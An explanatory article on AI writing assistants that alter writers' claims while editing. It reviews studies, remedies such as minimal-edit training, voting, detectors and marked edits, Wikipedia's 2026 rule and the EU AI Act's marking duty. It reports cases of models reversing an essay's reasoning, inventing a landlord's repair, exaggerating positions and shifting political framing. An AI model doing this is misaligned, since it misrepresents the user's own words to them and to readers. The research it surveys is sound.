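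A rewrite can change a claim and still get a high similarity score, and the human check was not designed to find such changes either. The top mark of 3 allowed "minor differences" in information, which could include a deleted "perhaps". All 20 pairs also came from a Reddit forum for creative writing. In the researchers' sample story, a model changed the sound of a prisoner's straps from a creak to a squeak, an edit that doesn't alter any opinion. A check of 20 political posts or scientific claims would have been more informative about opinions.

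The result is still hard to dismiss, because four careful readers would have noticed if these older models had routinely invented or reversed the main events of a story. But Sourati and colleagues use "core content" to mean roughly what a text is about and what happens in it, and an edited essay can keep all of that while changing what its writer claims. Claude Haiku's version of the essay on self-driving cars still discussed the same cars, weighed drawbacks against benefits and concluded that America wasn't ready, but it reversed the student's reason.

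Besides moving the embeddings of the student essays, the more uniform style may explain part of the apparent change in opinion on the 13 topics, because the opinion scores also come from embeddings. A polished post might score higher only because it resembles the better-written posts on one side of the argument.

Sourati and colleagues also found a political shift that could be interpreted either way. They trained classifiers to identify the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches, then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions. The classifiers attributed the rewritten speeches to Democrats more often than they did the originals, even when the speaker was a Republican. The rewrites may have kept every policy position and removed only some typically Republican vocabulary. Or the model could have replaced "illegal aliens" with "undocumented immigrants", which many Republicans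 would regard as a change to the claim. Someone would have to read the speeches to find out which happened more often.

The average opinion can also shift even when most texts are unchanged. An average shift of 0.02 could mean that a model moves every post slightly, or that it leaves nine posts in ten alone and moves the tenth by 0.2, for example from mild support at 0.6 to firm support at 0.8. In the second case, someone who checked 20 pairs by hand would expect to find only two that had changed, and could fairly report that the content was nearly always the same.

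## Whether changed claims can be prevented or only disclosed

A company that offers a writing assistant can try to stop it from changing claims, or it can let the changes happen and tell the writer about them. The main remedies differ in what they can catch:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Changes that the instructions rule out clearly | Changes the model doesn't recognize as changes |
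| Training for minimal edits | Needless rewording | A small edit that alters the claim |
| Warning from a second model | Differences in meaning that the second model recognizes | Slight weakening, and warnings the writer ignores |
| Marked edits, accepted one by one | Any change the writer reads and understands | Changes the writer approves without thinking |
| Open refusal | Every change to the texts it covers | Nothing, but the writer gets no help either |

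### Instructions that list the permitted edits

Telling a model to keep the writer's meaning is the easiest remedy, but it has not worked well. Tsirtsis and colleagues found directional shifts in models that already had such an instruction. Röttger and colleagues tested the remedy directly in a further experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. AI assistance made the writers' positions seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.2 points when the model had an extra 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. That difference could easily have been chance. The models were writing from lists of reasons, so the experiment is weaker evidence about edits to finished prose.

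The form of the instruction may be part of the problem. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) suggests that some grammar-correction prompts fail because they give the model a goal, such as "Fix the grammar and keep the meaning", without specifying which edits it may make. A prompt could instead permit changes to spelling, punctuation and verb agreement, and forbid changes to dates, hedges, causal words such as "because", and who holds an opinion. A model that followed these rules could not have thanked the tenant's landlord for looking into the leak.

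Such a list is much harder to write for neutralization. A misspelling is a mistake in any letter, but whether to change "revealing" to "alleging" depends on the facts. Forbidding this edit would keep the model from doing much of what Wikipedia's editors do, but if the list allowed it, the model would have to decide when to make it. Restraint also has a drawback, since GPT-4 missed more of the editors' own corrections when Ashkinaze and colleagues told it to edit minimally.

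### Training a model to leave text alone

Most research on over-editing concerns grammar. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines the task as correcting only what is clearly wrong, without making the text more fluent. It links over-editing to language models' initial training, in which they learn to predict likely text. A model trained this way will tend to replace even a deliberately unusual phrase with a common one.

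Researchers usually score these programs with a formula that penalizes unnecessary edits more than missed mistakes:

> F₀.₅ = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a program's edits that are correct, and recall is the share of the mistakes that it fixes. Suppose an essay contains 20 mistakes. One program makes 10 edits, eight of them correct, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Another makes 40 edits, 16 of them correct, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. On F0.5, a score that gives precision more weight than recall, the first program gets 0.67 and the second gets 0.44, although the second fixed twice as many mistakes.

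*Adapting LLMs* reports that carefully preparing the training examples, or their order, is enough to produce a successful minimal-edit model. It also describes a two-step alternative from 2024 in which one model corrects the text freely and another keeps only the minimal corrections.

A minimal-edit model should protect most claims by changing fewer words. But F₀.₅ counts all wrong edits equally. Changing "also" to "too" lowers the score as much as deleting "not", so a model could score well and still occasionally reverse a sentence's meaning. Training also depends on examples in which people agree about what needs correcting. Wikipedia's neutrality edits are a poor substitute because many of them correct the text by changing the claim.

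### Choosing between several versions

A developer can also reduce over-editing without training. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one model correct the same text several times, then keeps only the edits that appear in enough of the versions. If the tenant had written "leek" for "leak", the model might produce five versions that all correct the spelling, two of which also change "ignored" to "overlooked" and one of which adds a thank-you. A threshold of three votes would keep the spelling correction and discard the other edits. Raising the threshold makes the program keep fewer edits.

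Voting among several rewrites removes changes that a model makes only occasionally. It does little about a consistent shift in one direction, because a change that appears in most versions survives the vote. If a model usually turns "proves" into "suggests" in academic prose, at least three of five versions will probably contain that hedge.

Röttger and colleagues chose among AI-written versions to counter the shift toward more extreme positions. They trained one model to predict how extreme an AI-written paragraph would seem to readers, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The assistant then generated several paragraphs, and the program picked the one whose predicted position was closest to that predicted for the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

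Writers liked the selected paragraphs less, preferring them to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the selection. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the boost that AI normally gave to the writer's apparent confidence and clarity. Readers tend to see less extreme paragraphs as less confident. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone resolves this trade-off. The method also protects only the writer's overall position, so a paragraph could match that position exactly and still give a reason the writer doesn't believe.

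### A second model that compares the two versions

The program that Khondaker and colleagues built to warn users about changed meanings is part of a system called DetoxLLM, which works in three steps:

1. A language model explains what makes the message toxic, then rewrites it.
2. A second, smaller model, a version of BERT, compares the original with the rewrite and decides whether they mean the same.
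3. If the second model decides that they don't, the user gets a warning along with the rewrite.

The second model needed many pairs labelled "same meaning" or "different meaning" to learn from. The researchers labelled five pairs by hand and showed them to ChatGPT, which then supplied the labels for training. The detector therefore learned to label pairs as a 2023 language model did, including any softened claims that ChatGPT had labelled "same meaning".

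The researchers compared it with general paraphrase detectors, which had learned from a standard collection of sentence pairs that had nothing to do with abuse:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DetoxLLM's detector | 82.7% |
| BERT, general paraphrases | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa, general paraphrases | 76.4% |
| Sentence-BERT, general paraphrases | 50.0% |
| ELECTRA, general paraphrases | 35.5% |

Khondaker and colleagues say that their detector "comfortably" beats the others, but it leads the best of them by only 3.4 percentage points. Sentence-BERT's scores match those a program would get on a balanced test by always answering "same meaning".

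The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The same-meaning pairs were toxic sentences and human rewrites from ParaDetox. For the different-meaning pairs, the researchers took sentences that ParaDetox workers had found impossible to clean up and had their own model rewrite them. Since people wrote all the faithful rewrites and a model wrote all the unfaithful ones, a detector could have raised its score by recognizing machine-written prose. The researchers also assumed, plausibly, that all the model's rewrites had changed the meaning, but they did not check. The test was not designed to include subtle changes, such as replacing "killed" with "contributed to the deaths of".

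A detector that is 82.7% accurate would also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 rewrites change the meaning, which is close to the rate in El-Haj's Arabic data, and that the detector is equally accurate on changed and faithful rewrites. It would catch 83 of the 100 changed rewrites, but it would also flag about 155 of the 900 faithful ones. About two in three warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

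A warning of this kind also doesn't identify the claim that changed. DetoxLLM's explanations are more specific, and human evaluators gave 70% of them the top mark for being convincing. But they explain why the original was offensive, which could persuade a user to accept a rewrite without helping them check it. Listing the claims one by one would give the user something to check, but it would require extra requests to a model.

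### Whether writers notice a changed claim

All these warnings work only if the writer acts on them. Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers do, using 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Depending on the group, the message mentioned changes that earlier writers had disliked, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", changes they had liked, or both.

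Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own, and none of the messages changed either figure significantly. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard", though they add that people may read more carefully when more is at stake.

The experiment shows that a general warning is close to useless, but it doesn't show that marked edits are useless too. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still has to find the exaggeration, whereas a display that crosses out "might" and inserts "will" shows where it is.

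People seem less inclined to edit fluent prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers editing scientific abstracts changed AI-written ones substantially less than human-written ones. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they judged the AI-written ones closer to ready for submission. The study attributes the difference mainly to features of the text, such as its readability, rather than to beliefs about AI. Participants with only an undergraduate or master's degree made smaller changes, so people with less practice at academic writing may also be less likely to catch a claim that has become too strong.

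None of this work compares marked edits with unmarked ones, so there is very little evidence on whether marking helps. In the obvious experiment, researchers would ask people to write a paragraph, plant a few changed claims among harmless corrections, and show half the writers a clean copy and the other half a marked one. They would then count how many planted changes each group caught. Argyle and colleagues' gun policy chats come closest, because participants could accept or reject each suggestion, but nobody recorded how many of the accepted suggestions changed a claim.

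Marking edits can work only if there are few enough for the writer to read. GPT-4 changed so much of each Wikipedia sentence it neutralized that few writers would examine a whole page of its edits, so marking suits a program that already edits minimally. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that LinkedIn launched a proofreader for posts when it dropped its rewriting feature, which is a step toward minimal editing.

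Refusing to rewrite a text doesn't depend on the writer's attention in the same way, but the program has to direct the refusal to the writer. When Khondaker and colleagues asked general chat models to detoxify messages, the models often apologized for being unable to help. An automatic classifier judged 98% of one model's outputs non-toxic, partly because it counted these polite apologies as non-toxic. A platform that posted such outputs automatically would replace users' messages with the model's apologies.

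### Wikipedia's rule

English Wikipedia's March 2026 rule combines several of these remedies. The earlier guideline prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch, and Adair reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. The new rule, which editors accepted on 20 March, also prohibits using language models to rewrite existing content. In the wording Boing Boing quotes, the only exceptions are translating articles from other Wikipedias and suggesting "basic copyedits" to an editor's own writing, provided the editor reviews the suggestions.

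The stated reason for caution is that a changed sentence may no longer match its sources. Restricting editors to their own writing helps, because someone who has just written a sentence usually knows what they meant and has read the source. The rule also appears to exclude the use for which Pryzant and colleagues trained their models, since neutralizing other people's sentences means rewriting article content.

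An editor who checks the new sentence against its source should catch a claim that has become too strong. The source would still support a weakened claim, so the editor also has to compare the new sentence with the old one to catch it.

### The European duty to mark AI-generated text

The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure. Article 50(2), which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. When their systems generate text, images, audio or video, providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Readers may not notice the mark, because it is meant for software.

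A 2026 amendment changed the timetable and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones had until 2 December. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

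The duty doesn't apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". The deployer is the person or organization using the system, and the semantics are what the text means. This exempts a spellchecker but not a program that writes an article from a headline.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding on courts, distinguish edits that need a mark from those that don't. Translation is exempt, as are grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing that leave the substance, meaning, style and messaging unchanged. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections. For cases in between, the Commission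 calls for a "case-specific assessment".

It is not entirely clear whether a change of style alone requires a mark. Under the Commission's definition, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the text's meaning, style or intent. A perfect detoxification program would then have to mark its output, because it changes the style on purpose even when it keeps every claim. But in the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark, the style, structure and meaning all change, and a perfect program would not change the meaning.

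If only stylistic edits count as minor, whether an edit needs a mark depends on whether it changes the meaning. The tenant's thank-you letter clearly needs one under this test, because it describes a repair that never happened. A letter in which the assistant corrected the spelling and replaced "ignored" with "took no action" is much harder to classify. People who think bias can be removed without changing the claim would call this polishing, while people who think some bias is part of the claim would say the edit withdraws an accusation.

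An assistant that handles millions of texts can't refer each one to a lawyer. The Commission says that when a system can make both minor and substantial changes, the duty doesn't apply to the text with minor ones. A provider that wants to use this exemption therefore needs some way to tell the two apart automatically. It has three obvious options:

- It can go by the request and treat everything under "fix the grammar" as exempt. It would then leave unmarked the student essay in which Claude Haiku reversed the reason for opposing self-driving cars.
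- It can use a similarity score. Measures based on shared words would pass a sentence with "Critics say" in front of it, and the provider would have an incentive to set a lenient threshold.
- It can mark everything. A corrected comma and a reversed conclusion would then carry the same mark, and nobody could use it to find the changed claims.

Marking everything is the safest of these options for a provider worried about fines, and readers would at least know that AI was involved. But even a correct mark doesn't record what the original said.

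Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or manipulated text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can reasonably rely on this exemption if its editors check the claims. If they review text as lightly as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did, the exemption will cover articles whose claims nobody has compared with the reporter's draft.

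### The gap that the Oxford researchers describe

Tsirtsis and colleagues, several of whom work at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue that European law leaves a "severe accountability gap". In their view, it is legal for a model to push users' posts in one direction. They examine the other provisions that might apply and find each one doubtful:

- Providers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for changes of opinion in edited text.
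- The most capable models are subject to extra duties concerning "systemic risks", but a biased edit probably isn't serious enough to count.
- Stricter rules cover AI intended to influence elections, and a tool for improving posts has no such intention.
- The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to civic discourse, but judges might not accept that biased editing is one without proof that it affects readers.

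The paper's statement that the AI Act is not yet in force is out of date, but this doesn't affect its argument about what the Act covers. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, co-author Sandra Wachter calls AI-mediated communication a subtle form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with".

The researchers think that requiring disclosure of all AI-generated content might make readers more critical, though they want more research on how labels affect trust. But neither a label on a post nor a writer's approval of each edit would reveal a directional shift, which shows up only across many posts. The provider could test for such a shift before releasing an assistant by running it on posts from both sides and comparing the averages.
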